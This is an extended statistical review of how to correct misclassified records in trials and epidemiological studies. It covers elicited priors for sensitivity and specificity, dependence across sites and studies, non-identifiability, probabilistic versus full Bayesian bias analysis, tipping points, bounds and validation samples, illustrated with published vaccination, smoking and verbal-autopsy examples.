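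For a few important sites, the facilitator can ask, "If site A turned out worse than you thought, would you change your figure for site B?" A numerical answer can be converted into a correlation. Suppose the coordinator expects 7% at both sites and is equally unsure about each. If she learned that site A's rate was 10% and would then expect 8.5% at site B, her figure for B would have risen half as much as A's, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. If she would still expect 7%, she is treating the sites as unrelated. Answering this question is easier than stating a correlation directly, as the QUATRO centres had to do.

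An expert can also express the link as a probability. In *Expert Elicitation Research Topics*, Aspinall (2013) gives the example of asking how likely ice discharge from the Greenland ice sheet is to exceed its median if meltwater runoff exceeds its own. An answer of 50% means no link. Converting other answers to correlations requires a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Under the most common model, the normal copula, 67% means a correlation of 0.5 and 80% means about 0.8. *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the SHELF software, uses this copula to link two proportions. The expert's quartiles are 12%, 15% and 20% for one and 15%, 20% and 25% for the other. The software fits a Beta distribution to each proportion before joining them, so the method would suit two error rates.

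The normal copula is a poor choice if the sites' error rates are most strongly related when they are high. Aspinall also asks the question at the 95th percentile, where the answer depends on the copula. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, if site A's rate is above its 95th percentile, site B's has only about a one in four chance of being above its own. But if site A's rate could only be that high because the state registry link had failed, and site B uses the same link, site B would almost certainly be badly affected too. In that case the analyst should model the failure explicitly by giving it a probability and raising both rates when it happens.

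*Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (2021) compares copulas with the SHELF extension method, using an asthma drug as the example. In the extension method, experts judge one quantity, then judge the second supposing that the first takes particular values. The thesis *Bayesian adjustment for misclassification bias and prior elicitation for dependent parameters* develops a way to elicit a prior for a correlation, and notes that research on eliciting dependent quantities is limited, although analysts often need it.

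### Different error rates for each study in a meta-analysis

Meta-analysts face the same problem with studies instead of sites. *Adjusted Likelihoods for Synthesizing Empirical Evidence from Studies that Differ in Quality* (Wolpert and Mengersen, 2004) combines 29 studies of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in women recorded as never having smoked. Some of these women had smoked, some were wrongly classed as exposed or unexposed, and some were misdiagnosed.

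Wolpert and Mengersen set each study's error rates from the penalty points that the US Environmental Protection Agency had assigned for poor quality control. They used published estimates to put the share of smokers who deny ever having smoked at 5%, and doubled it for each penalty point. The denial rate ranged from 3.5% in the best studies to 10% in the worst. They used the same doubling rule for exposure.

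The correction changed the combined odds ratio from 1.30 to 1.37, and the 95% credible interval from 0.80–2.07 to 0.85–2.22. But the interval does not include uncertainty in the error rates. If the true denial rate were 8% in a typical study instead of 5%, the assumed rates in all 29 studies would be too low together. Wolpert and Mengersen did allow the effect of smoke to be correlated between studies, at about two-thirds within the same group of countries and one-third between groups. They note that the error rates could have a joint prior too, but did not pursue it.

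Their checks suggest it would have mattered. If the true odds ratio were 1.3, the observed one could be as low as 1.22 if denial was twice as common among unexposed women, or as high as 1.63 if it was twice as common among exposed women. (Their text describes the unexposed as having the higher rate in both cases, which must be a slip.) With the highest published error rates for exposure, the combined odds ratio rose to 1.87, but one large study would then have had about −10 lung cancers among its unexposed women.

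Lian, Hodges and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian approach for correcting exposure misclassification in meta-analysis*, object that this approach takes both the typical error rates and their variation between studies mainly from expert opinion or published estimates. Expert opinion can introduce cognitive bias, and using published estimates directly ignores their uncertainty. The criticism of published estimates fits Wolpert and Mengersen better, since they took most of their rates from the literature.

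Lian and colleagues instead estimate the variation from data. They combined 14 studies of smoking and nerve damage in people with diabetes with nine studies that had checked self-reported smoking against cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Sensitivity in the nine studies ranged from 82% to 100% and specificity from 91% to 100%. They treated the error rates of all 23 studies as draws from one distribution, which they estimated mainly from the nine cotinine studies. The odds ratio was 1.25 (95% credible interval 0.81 to 2.02) with the correction for misclassification and 1.19 (0.85 to 1.65) without it.

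Their simulations show that it is also a mistake to assume that error rates are too closely related across studies. The simulations used 1,000 datasets with a true odds ratio of 2.25 and error rates that varied between studies.

| Assumption about error rates | Typical estimated odds ratio | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.53 | 6% |
| Same rates in every study | 2.82 | 86% |
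| Rates vary around a common average | 2.48 | 96% |

When the model assumed that every study had the same sensitivity, its intervals for average sensitivity contained the true value only 11% of the time, compared with 94% when it allowed sensitivity to vary between studies.

This approach needs validation studies and a judgement that they resemble the other studies. According to *Adjusting for misclassification of an exposure in an individual participant data meta-analysis* (2021), this assumption allows analysts to include studies that never checked their records, but it implies that error rates depend only on characteristics of the study. If error rates also depend on patient characteristics such as age, the model has to account for that before a clinic with mostly older patients can borrow the error rates of a clinic with mostly younger ones.

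*When Bayes goes bad* describes the same kind of model for a COVID-19 antibody test, but its Melbourne survey had only one validation dataset, in which the test detected 97 of 102 known infections and was correctly negative for 797 of 800 uninfected samples. One dataset can't show how much accuracy varies from place to place, so an analyst who wants to allow for that variation has to judge how large it is.

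### Sensitivity and specificity

The two error rates at a single site can also be linked. If a clinic accepts patients' word that they had a vaccine elsewhere, it will record more real vaccinations and more false ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Differences in diligence can instead make sensitivity and specificity rise together, because careful clinics may do better on both.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, extended the Bayesian correction to priors that include the correlation between sensitivity and specificity, and applied it to a case–control study of cigarette smoking and invasive pneumococcal disease, a severe bacterial infection. The direction of the correlation matters because a higher sensitivity lowers the corrected share of positives, as there are fewer missed positives to add, while a higher specificity raises it,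 as there are fewer false positives to remove.

Suppose a study observes a share of 45%, and the priors put sensitivity most likely at 80% and specificity at 90%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The corrected share is 50%. Its standard deviation is about 5.1 points if sensitivity and specificity are independent, 6.2 if their correlation is −0.5 and 3.6 if it is +0.5. Independent priors would therefore understate the uncertainty where sites with higher sensitivity tend to have lower specificity.

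In the smoking data of Lian and colleagues, the estimated correlation between sensitivity and specificity across studies was about −0.5, which suggests a trade-off between the two. But models with and without the correlation fitted the data about equally well, and both gave an odds ratio of 1.25. Where specificity is close to 100%, as in most vaccination records, the correlation matters little because the false-positive rate can vary only slightly.

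### How much measured error rates vary

Choosing the site component of a prior requires knowing how much real sites differ. Across the four US care organisations whose flu records were surveyed in 2009, sensitivity had a standard deviation of 16 points. Four organisations are too few to estimate this well, but the 3 points in the example looks small by comparison.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns causes of death. Many countries rely on verbal autopsy, in which interviewers ask the family about the dead person's symptoms and an algorithm assigns a cause. The CHAMPS research network has checked some of these results against tissue samples and laboratory tests. Earlier analyses pooled CHAMPS data from all countries, which assumes the algorithms make the same errors everywhere.

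Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, found that the errors differed substantially between six countries. But they had only 570 newborn deaths, fewer than four for each combination of country, true cause and assigned cause, which was too few to estimate each country's rates separately. Their model therefore starts from a pattern shared by all countries, in which an algorithm either recognises the true cause or assigns one of the causes it tends to favour regardless of the true one. With five causes, this pattern takes nine numbers instead of 20. The model then lets each country's rates differ from the pattern as far as its data justify.

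*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 1,379 newborn deaths and 1,080 deaths of older children under five. For newborns who died of sepsis, meningitis or other infections, one algorithm's sensitivity was 6% in South Africa and 31% in Kenya. For newborns, the country-specific estimates were 34% to 38% closer to the observed rates than the pooled ones, depending on the algorithm. For older children, they were 13% to 24% closer. The real improvements are probably smaller, because the comparison uses the data the model was fitted to, and a more flexible model nearly always fits such data better.

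Some causes of error are shared across sites and others are local. The algorithm checks possible causes of death in a fixed order with sepsis near the end, so it assigned only two of 61 infection deaths correctly, although 37 met its criteria for sepsis. This order is the same in every country, but the share of missing answers varies. To detect suffocation at birth, the algorithm needs to know how soon the baby first cried, and interviewers had no answer to that question for 7 of 20 relevant deaths in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa.

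For a country with no checked deaths, the model uses the pooled rates and makes them more uncertain the more the measured countries differ. *VA-Calibration* (2026) describes software that corrects national figures with such estimates. A trial with checked records at seven clinics could treat an eighth the same way. Its staff would then only have to judge whether the eighth clinic is unusual, though nobody could confirm their answer without checked records there.

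## Can the data correct a wrong prior?

In most Bayesian analyses, the data outweigh a poor prior as they accumulate. This rarely happens with an error rate that nobody has checked, because many different rates fit the same records.

### Why a larger study doesn't settle it

If no entry is false, the clinic's 300 recorded vaccinations among 1,000 patients could mean, for example, that 400 patients are vaccinated and the records include 75% of them, or that 500 are vaccinated and the records include 60%. The probability of any other count is also the same under both combinations, so no count could be evidence for one over the other. Statisticians call a model non-identified when different values of its unknowns predict the same data.

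A larger study measures the recorded share more precisely, but this narrows the interval for the true share only up to a point. The table gives approximate 95% intervals when the recorded share is 30%.

| Patients | Sensitivity known to be 67% | Staff 95% sure that sensitivity is between 60% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41–49% | 39–52% |
| 10,000 | 43–46% | 40–50% |
| 100,000 | 44–45% | 40–50% |

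The interval in the last column stops narrowing at 40% to 50%. These limits come from applying the correction formula to the staff's range for sensitivity: 30% ÷ 75% is 40%, and 30% ÷ 60% is 50%. If the staff are wrong about sensitivity, the interval is wrong too, however many patients the study has.

Greenland proves a general version of this for any misclassified yes-or-no fact. The error here is the recorded share minus the true share. The probability of the observed count depends only on the recorded share, so every size of error fits the data equally well if the true share changes to match. Greenland warns that in such studies nobody can guarantee that the posterior will be a better guide than the prior.

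### What the records can rule out

The recorded share has to lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity. This limit was very loose for the clinic, but it can be tight in other data. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, reanalysed a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer in which about 95% of the 367 cancer patients and 86% of the 643 controls said they drank coffee every day. Apart from chance, sensitivity must therefore be at least 95%. About two-thirds of the prior for sensitivity lay below that, so the posterior was much narrower than the prior. The same counts require only that specificity exceed about 14%, and its posterior hardly differed from its prior.

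Knowing more about sensitivity did not make the result precise. The odds ratio was 2.75 before correction, and its 95% credible interval after correction ran from 1.99 to 75. If sensitivity is barely above 95%, nearly all the cancer patients drank coffee, which makes their odds of drinking it very large.

*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software, states that the observed data cannot supply the error rates. The coffee study is an exception because nearly everyone reported the exposure. Gustafson and McCandless call such data unusual in epidemiology, where exposures are more often rare and the counts are more likely to rule out low specificities.

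Among the values that remain possible, the data favor some only slightly over others. Suppose the team considered every true share from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing the 30%. The recorded share could then have been anything up to 75% with a sensitivity of 75%, but only up to 60% with a sensitivity of 60%, so the lower sensitivity made a result of 30% 1.25 times as likely. A Bayesian analysis therefore multiplies the prior odds of the lower sensitivity against the higher one by 1.25, whether there are a thousand patients or a million. This factor also depends on what the team believed about the true share, which cannot be determined from the records.

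An analyst who works with the hidden-positive rate, as in the veterans' trial, learns even less from the data. Anywhere from none to all of the patients without a recorded dose could have been vaccinated elsewhere, and the recorded counts would be the same. A regression can give less weight to rates that imply unusual uptake at one clinic compared with similar clinics. But it cannot detect an error shared by every clinic in one arm, because such an error cannot be distinguished from an effect of the training.

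### Drawing from the prior or weighing by fit

Analysts use two main computations to combine a prior for error rates with the counts. Monte Carlo bias analysis, which many epidemiologists call probabilistic bias analysis, repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity from the prior.
2. Correct the counts with them and calculate the odds ratio.
3. Add a random amount to allow for chance in the original sample.

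The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Every draw counts equally unless it implies a negative number of people. A full Bayesian analysis starts from the same prior but gives more weight to draws that make the observed counts more probable. It also needs priors for the quantities being estimated, such as the true share in each group.

MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, compared probabilistic bias analysis with Bayesian analysis for case–control studies. They found that the results can differ substantially, but often under unrealistic priors that are fairly easy to detect. Otherwise, the methods perform about equally well. According to Yang and colleagues, the agreement depends on treating impossible draws similarly and giving the true shares flat priors. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*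 adds that results are nearly identical when the data can do little to update the prior.

Gustafson and McCandless give an example of such agreement in the same coffee data for a different problem, an unmeasured factor that might affect both coffee drinking and cancer. The Monte Carlo interval for the odds ratio was 1.64 to 4.59, and weighting the draws by fit changed it only to 1.69 to 4.79.

In the worked example for Yang and colleagues' software, the prior conflicts severely with the data. In an Israeli study, 0.56% of people with rheumatoid arthritis and 0.42% of people without it had a recorded diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The prior, taken from 55 studies of screening questionnaires, was centred on a specificity of about 75%, which would mean falsely diagnosing about a quarter of people without bipolar disorder. The recorded shares are possible only if specificity is above 99.5%.

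With sensitivity and specificity fixed at their averages, the full Bayesian model gave a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.02 to 36. Its prior for the odds ratio ranged from 0.02 to 50, so the counts had contributed almost nothing. Letting sensitivity and specificity vary gave an interval of about 0.03 to 64, compared with 1.01 to 1.74 without correction. Yang and colleagues attribute the wider intervals to low sensitivity and specificity. A more basic problem is that the accuracy of screening questionnaires is probably a poor guide to the accuracy of diagnoses in a health insurer's files.

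A Monte Carlo analysis would have made this conflict obvious, because nearly every draw would have implied a negative number of people with bipolar disorder. The full Bayesian analysis returned an interval that an analyst could mistake for a finding. Plotting the prior and posterior for each error rate together, as Gustafson and McCandless do, would reveal the conflict.

### Smoking records with planted errors

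Researchers can test a correction on data where they know the truth. Corbin, Haslett and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of sensitivity-specificity imputation, direct imputation and fully Bayesian analysis*, treated the smoking histories in a New Zealand lung cancer study as correct. They then reclassified 20% of smokers as never-smokers and 10% of never-smokers as smokers, at the same rates in cases and controls. This lowered the sex-adjusted odds ratio for smoking from 8.18 to 3.08.

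The table shows how well three analyses recovered the odds ratio of 8.18. Each cell gives the median odds ratio and its 95% interval. "Vague" and "informed" describe the priors for how common smoking was and how strongly it was linked to cancer.

| Prior for sensitivity | Prior for specificity | Monte Carlo | Full Bayesian, vague | Full Bayesian, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (60–82%) | 80% (68–90%) | 15.3 (4.8–48) | 18.5 (6.7–86) | 12.1 (5.7–35) |
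| 80% (68–90%) | 90% (80–96%) | 8.2 (3.0–23) | 11.6 (4.4–49) | 8.0 (4.2–22) |
| 80% (54–98%) | 90% (59–99%) | 9.1 (2.2–64) | 12.1 (3.6–65) | 7.1 (3.3–24) |
| 90% (80–96%) | 99% (97–100%) | 4.1 (2.6–8.1) | 4.8 (2.9–18) | 4.5 (3.1–8.1) |

On a log scale, all of these estimates are closer to the truth than 3.08 is. But the prior's centre largely determines the result, which ranges from about half the true odds ratio to more than double. Corbin and colleagues state that the intervals from both methods always included the true value, but two upper limits in the last row, 8.09 and 8.12, fall just below it.

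Fixing the error rates at single values was riskier. With sensitivity correctly fixed at 80% and specificity at 90%, the estimate was 8.00. With sensitivity fixed at 90% instead, the estimate was 4.38, and its interval of 3.07 to 6.26 excluded the true value.

The informed analysis did well partly because its prior for the odds ratio among women was centred on 6.93, not far from the answer. When Corbin and colleagues kept the correctly centred error rates but moved the centre of this prior, the estimate became 6.7 with a centre of 3.5 and 10.6 with a centre of 14. A Monte Carlo version drew predictive values, the family of rates that includes the hidden-positive rate, and its estimates were even closer to the prior centres, at 4.8 and 12.6. Someone who states a hidden-positive rate for each group is therefore also making an assumption about the effect under study.

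The full Bayesian analysis with vague priors gave a higher odds ratio than Monte Carlo under every prior for the error rates. Corbin and colleagues suggest this is because Monte Carlo understates the uncertainty about how many people in each group really smoked. A slight lean towards lower sensitivities probably also contributes, because it multiplies across the four groups of male and female cases and controls.

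The experiment also casts doubt on a common rule of thumb. *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to the episensr software, recommends shifting the priors upwards if the program deletes more than 10% of draws, which it does by default when they imply negative counts. In the smoking data, 76% of male cases had a record of smoking, so sensitivity had to be higher than that, but 31% of the draws from the prior centred on the true value, 80%, were too low. (Corbin and colleagues raised them to 77% instead of deleting them.) Under the rule, the analyst would have shifted this prior even though its centre was correct. Less than 1% of the draws from the prior centred on 90% were too low, but that prior recovered only half the true odds ratio, so a small share of impossible draws is no evidence that the range is right. A large share is still a good reason to ask the staff about their range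 again.

### Wrongly assuming equal errors

Corbin and colleagues introduced the same errors in cases and controls, and their corrections correctly assumed this. Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014), in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They simulated 10,000 people, of whom a tenth had a disease (the cases) and about a tenth had been exposed to a possible cause. The exposure records had a sensitivity and specificity of about 90%, but they were five percentage points more accurate for cases in some simulations and five points less accurate in others.

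| True odds ratio | Records more accurate for | No correction | Corrected, assuming equal errors | Corrected, assuming the right difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Cases | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 1.00 | Non-cases | 1.42 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| 1.29 | Cases | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| 1.29 | Non-cases | 1.61 | 2.28 | 1.29 |

Assuming equal errors made the estimate worse in all four rows. Equal errors shrink a difference between groups, so correcting for them enlarges the observed difference. Here the correction also enlarged the false difference that the unequal errors had created.

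Assuming unequal errors by default is no safer. When the errors were in fact equal and the true odds ratio was 1.29, the uncorrected estimate was 1.12. Assuming the records were five points more accurate for cases gave an estimate of about 1.81, and assuming they were five points less accurate gave about 0.68.

Even when each rate had a prior distribution extending five percentage points either side of its most likely value, many of the resulting intervals missed the true value. Most of the mistakes were also hard to detect from the counts. When the true odds ratio was 1, only one of the twelve wrong assumptions that Johnson and colleagues tried produced negative odds ratios in more than 10% of draws.

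Johnson and colleagues then used real data on 8,123 American women who had reported their height and weight and also had them measured. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53 with self-reported obesity. Corrections based on error rates from published studies gave odds ratios of 6.39 to 9.37. The best correction was based on the assumption that women with diabetes reported more accurately, which was true of sensitivity (92% for women with diabetes and 83% for the others). All the corrections moved the estimate in the right direction, but those based on wrong assumptions overshot and ended further from 6.06 than the uncorrected 5.53.

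Johnson and colleagues recommend reporting results under several assumptions about whether the groups' errors are equal. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* does this with one version that assumes equal errors and two that do not.

### Right on average

In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, Paul Gustafson and Sander Greenland defend Bayesian intervals even though the data cannot correct the prior. They imagine a research group running a long series of studies, each with its own true effect and its own errors. If the group's prior matches the way these true values vary from study to study, 95% of its 95% credible intervals will contain the truth. This follows from how a posterior is calculated, even when the model is non-identified. Conventional confidence intervals lack this guarantee because they are calculated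 as if the errors were known, usually to be zero.

They illustrate this with simulated surveys of 500 people in which typically a third do not respond. Nobody knows how far the non-responders differ from the responders, so the problem has the same structure as an unknown error rate. Their prior allows the non-responders' odds of having the outcome to be between about one-seventh and seven times the responders' odds. They then vary the true difference.

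| True difference in odds | Intervals containing the truth, ignoring non-response | Intervals containing the truth, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 times either way, as the prior assumes | 42% | 95% |
| Up to 2.7 times either way | 67% | 100% |
| Up to 20 times either way | 30% | 80% |
| Always 7 times higher | 9% | 71% |

The Bayesian intervals were on average 28 percentage points wide, compared with 11 for the intervals that ignored non-response. Their coverage was better in every row, but it reached 95% only when the prior was at least as wide as the true distribution. A mismatch between the two matters less when the data identify the effect. In another of Gustafson and Greenland's simulations, 92% of the intervals contained the true value when the prior had half the correct variance, and 97% did when it had double.

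The defence therefore depends on the spread of the prior, and experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. In a very large study, the credible interval for the true share is the staff's range for sensitivity converted by the formula, so it contains the truth as often as their range does. If clinic staff judged sensitivity no better than McKenzie and colleagues' participants judged percentages in their own field, the resulting 90% credible intervals would contain the true share only 44% of the time.

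Gustafson and Greenland suggest checking this by simulation before relying on an interval. The analyst draws true error rates from a distribution that differs from the staff's prior, simulates a study with each, runs the planned analysis with the staff's prior, and counts how often the interval contains the truth. For the staff who are 95% sure that sensitivity is between 60% and 75%, the analyst can calculate the result for a very large study directly. If the true sensitivities at such clinics vary twice as widely around the same centre, only about 67% of the 95% intervals will contain the truth. If they vary half as widely, nearly all will, but the intervals will be wider than necessary. A prior that is too wide is therefore safer than one that is too narrow.

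One objection is that a trial happens once, with one set of error rates, so being right on average does not show that this interval is right. Gustafson and Greenland treat the next study as a random draw from all the studies the group might do. That is reasonable if the group has some idea of how error rates vary across such studies, but much less reasonable if its prior is one coordinator's guess about one clinic.

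Earlier studies can bring a prior closer to reality. In a simple simulation where each study's data identified its own effect, intervals from a badly centred prior at first contained the true effect less than 80% of the time, but coverage rose quickly towards 95% as the model learned from earlier studies. Correcting a prior on error rates this way would require earlier studies in which somebody had checked the records.

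## When do scenarios, bounds or a validation sample serve better than an elicited prior?

With an elicited prior, the final credible interval combines opinion and data, and a reader who sees only the interval can't tell how much came from each. Mak, Best and Rushton object in *Robust Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Case–Control Studies with Uncertain Exposure Misclassification Probabilities* that it is unclear what readers who disagree with the prior can conclude from the result. Scenarios and bounds avoid stating how likely each error rate is, and a validation sample replaces opinion with checked records.

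### How large would the error have to be?

A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest error that would overturn a finding. In the veterans' trial, the uncertainty was about what fraction of patients with no registry record had been vaccinated. Interpolating between the nine published scenarios shows that if this fraction was 25% in the training arm, the estimated benefit disappears once it reaches about 39% under usual care. If it was 50% in the training arm, the benefit disappears at about 54% under usual care. Readers can judge whether such a gap between the arms is plausible without accepting anyone's prior.

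Heng and Shaw (2022), in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*, define the "warning accuracy" as the accuracy of the records at or below which the true outcomes could lead to a different conclusion. Their example is a trial of finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed the cancer in 803 of 4,368 men on the drug and 1,147 of 4,692 on placebo, but they found more high-grade cancers, the dangerous kind, in the finasteride group (280 of 4,358 men against 237 of 4,679).

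A simple test on these counts shows that the high-grade finding depends more on accurate diagnosis than the preventive effect does. About 190 missed cancers in the finasteride group would make the preventive effect statistically non-significant, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 98% across the trial. About 19 wrong diagnoses would do the same to the high-grade result, so even 99.8% accuracy might not be enough. These are worst cases, because they assume that every error falls in one group and in one direction. That is plausible here, since Heng and Shaw point out that some treatments change the size of an organ and so make a disease easier or harder to detect.

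For some studies, a bound takes only a single division. According to *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the largest factor by which the treatment could raise the probability of a recorded outcome among people with the same true outcome. In the veterans' trial, 38.9% of patients at trained clinics and 34.4% at the others had a recorded dose, a risk ratio of 1.13. If the training made a recorded dose at most 5% more likely for patients of the same true status, the true ratio is at least 1.08, ignoring chance. If 90% of vaccinations were recorded at trained clinics and 79% elsewhere, that could explain the whole difference.

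A tipping point can also look reassuring for the wrong reason. *Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer* found that, if women with and without cancer misreported supplements equally, the apparent protective effect would reverse only with a sensitivity below 60% and a specificity below 30%. But any study would pass this test, because equal errors can reverse the direction of an odds ratio only when sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, meaning the answers are worse than guesses. The informative analysis let the errors differ between the two groups. The direction then reversed when women without cancer reported more accurately, which the researchers considered unlikely.

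A tipping point shows how large the errors would have to be to overturn a result, but not whether they are that large. *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, a study of side-effect reports, states that its tipping path "did not estimate how much under-recording occurred". It uses four definitions of "overturned", from the loss of statistical significance to an estimate that reaches 1. A team should choose its definition before it sees the results.

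### Limits without a distribution

When firm limits exist, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest results they allow. In the veterans' trial, the fraction of undocumented patients with a hidden vaccination must lie between 0 and 100% in each arm. Applying the corrected-odds formula to the most extreme combinations gives odds ratios from about 0.72 to 1.51, before allowing for chance. These bounds require no opinion about the undocumented patients, but they are valid only if registry files showing no dose are right.

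The bounds are too wide to be useful, but they narrow to between 0.94 and 1.15 if the team agrees only that the fractions in the two arms are within 10 percentage points of each other. Staff may find that judgement easier to defend than a distribution for each arm.

Mak and colleagues extend the idea to Bayesian analysis. The analyst specifies a range for each unknown, called the feasible region, and a computer searches it for the lowest and highest posterior medians. This addresses the objection about disagreeing readers, because a reader whose beliefs about the error rates fall inside the region, and who shares the prior for the odds ratio, must get a posterior median between these two values.

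Mak and colleagues use a study of childhood leukaemia and electromagnetic fields as their example. Strong fields were present in the homes of 45 of 624 children with leukaemia and 28 of 615 without, an odds ratio of 1.63. Researchers took some measurements years after the relevant period, so the errors could be severe. Mak and colleagues first fixed sensitivity at 30% and specificity at 95%, as if both were known, and tried four priors for the other quantities. The median odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 4.87 across these priors. With errors this large, the result depends on the other priors even when the error rates are known exactly.

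They then allowed sensitivity to range from 10% to 50%, specificity from 95% to 100% and the true share of exposed controls from 1% to 5%, and limited how far the errors could differ between the two groups. Within these limits, the posterior median ranged from 0.90 to 84.8. The upper extreme implies that 1% of healthy children but about 46% of children with leukaemia lived with strong fields, which hardly anyone would believe. A feasible region treats the values behind that extreme the same as any others it contains, while a prior could give them almost no weight.

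Choosing the limits of the region also takes judgement. Mak and colleagues suggest that, when the region is wide, analysts should use the method to find which error rates would make the data informative. In their example, the evidence for a link was stronger if specificity was above 97% in both groups, while differences in sensitivity between the groups hardly mattered. A team with money for only one check should therefore use it to measure the false-positive rate.

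### Checking some of the records

A validation sample provides data for estimating misclassification rates, so analysts don't have to rely on expert judgment. But the bias in a trial's result depends mainly on how much those rates differ between arms, and a small validation sample estimates that difference imprecisely.

The table shows how precisely the team would know the gap between the arms of the veterans' trial after checking a random sample in each. Of the patients with no recorded dose, registries confirmed a vaccination for 5.8% on average, and another 13.9% had no registry record. The table assumes that a quarter of the patients with no registry record had been vaccinated, which makes the overall hidden-positive rate about 9%.

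| Patients checked in each arm | Drawn from all patients with no recorded dose | Drawn only from those with no registry record |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | ±2.4 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±1.7 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±0.8 points |

Each point of difference changes the odds ratio by about 3%, so checking 100 patients per arm at random would leave the odds ratio uncertain by about 25% either way. Concentrating the same calls on the undocumented patients would reduce this to about 5%, because the registry already accounts for the others. The true ranges would be somewhat wider, since patients at the same site tend to be similar. The team's prior for one system was as informative as if the team had checked about 2,200 records.

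Counts from a validation sample can also supply priors without elicitation. Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, reanalyse a study of night shifts and breast cancer that compared women's answers with payroll records. Of 58 women with cancer who had worked nights, 50 reported it. Adding one to each count, which corresponds to starting from a uniform prior, gives a Beta(51, 9) prior for sensitivity. The original study treated the measured rates as exact and reported an odds ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.16). Accounting for uncertainty in those rates gave a median odds ratio of 0.97 and a credible interval of 0.30 to 1.71, even though the validation covered 225 women with cancer and 1,800 without.

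### When the checked patients are not a random sample

People who answer a survey differ from those who don't. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) deals with this in a trial at 30 children's clinics, where doctors were to advise parents on storing guns safely and offer them a free cable lock. All the clinics had a reminder in the electronic record ("nudge"), and half also had training and other support ("nudge+"). At about 47,000 visits, doctors recorded whether they had delivered the programme, and 4,621 parents reported whether they had received it.

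Treating the parents' answers as the truth gives these error rates.

| Measure of the doctors' records | Nudge+ | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 679 of 810 (84%) | 393 of 680 (58%) |
| Specificity | 1,062 of 1,368 (78%) | 1,388 of 1,763 (79%) |
| Hidden-positive rate | 131 of 1,193 (11%) | 287 of 1,675 (17%) |

The 26-point difference in sensitivity is far larger than the 10 points the talc experts allowed between their groups. A panel could easily miss it, because both arms used the same template in the same kind of clinic.

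According to the doctors' records, the extra support raised delivery by 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 30.3). After correction, the estimate was 11.1 points, and its interval, from −1.3 to 23.5, included zero. The estimate changed little, but a team relying on the usual significance test would have changed its conclusion.

Parents who received the programme may have been more willing to answer the survey. Isenberg and colleagues allow for this, but they assume that, among parents with the same experience and measured characteristics, answering did not depend on what the doctor had recorded. That is reasonable for parents who never see the record. It would be less reasonable for the veterans, because those who visit often probably answer the telephone more readily and have more complete records, so the analysis would have to include the number of visits.

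In simulations where the error rates depended on patients' characteristics and the analysis ignored this, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% to 85% of the time. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to dementia diagnoses, with brain autopsies as the better source. Their method assumes the same error rates in both treatment groups, which would have been badly wrong in the gun-safety trial.

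Even with validation data, an analyst has to make assumptions that can change the result. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* compared 11,180 Americans' descriptions of their diet with what they recalled eating on one or two days. The self-descriptions had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. With the same validation data, the corrected odds ratio for low bone density was 2.16 (95% interval 1.06 to 4.94) if the errors were assumed equal in people with and without the condition, and 1.33 (0.45 to 3.54) if they could differ. The dietary recall was also a doubtful standard, since somebody who ate no meat on one or two days is not necessarily a vegetarian.

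### Estimating the errors from patients' characteristics

Some methods aim to estimate error rates without checked records or an elicited prior. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* fits two linked regressions, one for the true outcome and one for how people report it. The information about error rates comes from the shape of the relationship between the predictors and the reported outcome. Suppose almost none of the youngest people have a disease, and it becomes steadily more common with age until nearly everybody has it. The recorded share will then level off near 1 − specificity among the youngest people and near the sensitivity among the oldest.

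The method must assume that the curve for the true outcome has the shape the model gives it, and that the characteristics contain no errors. It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, because the model would fit the data equally well with "sick" and "healthy" swapped.

The paper applies the method to 12,731 American survey respondents, of whom 5% reported a past heart attack. It estimates that men's reports have a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 94.4%, and women's 59.1% and 97.1%. These estimates do not fit the survey, because with a true share of 5%, which is also the paper's estimate, about 9% of men and 6% of women would have reported a heart attack, more than the 5% observed overall. A Bayesian version of the same model also found no clear difference in sensitivity between men and women. The outcome is so rare in these data that the curve never approaches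 its upper plateau, which leaves very little information about sensitivity.

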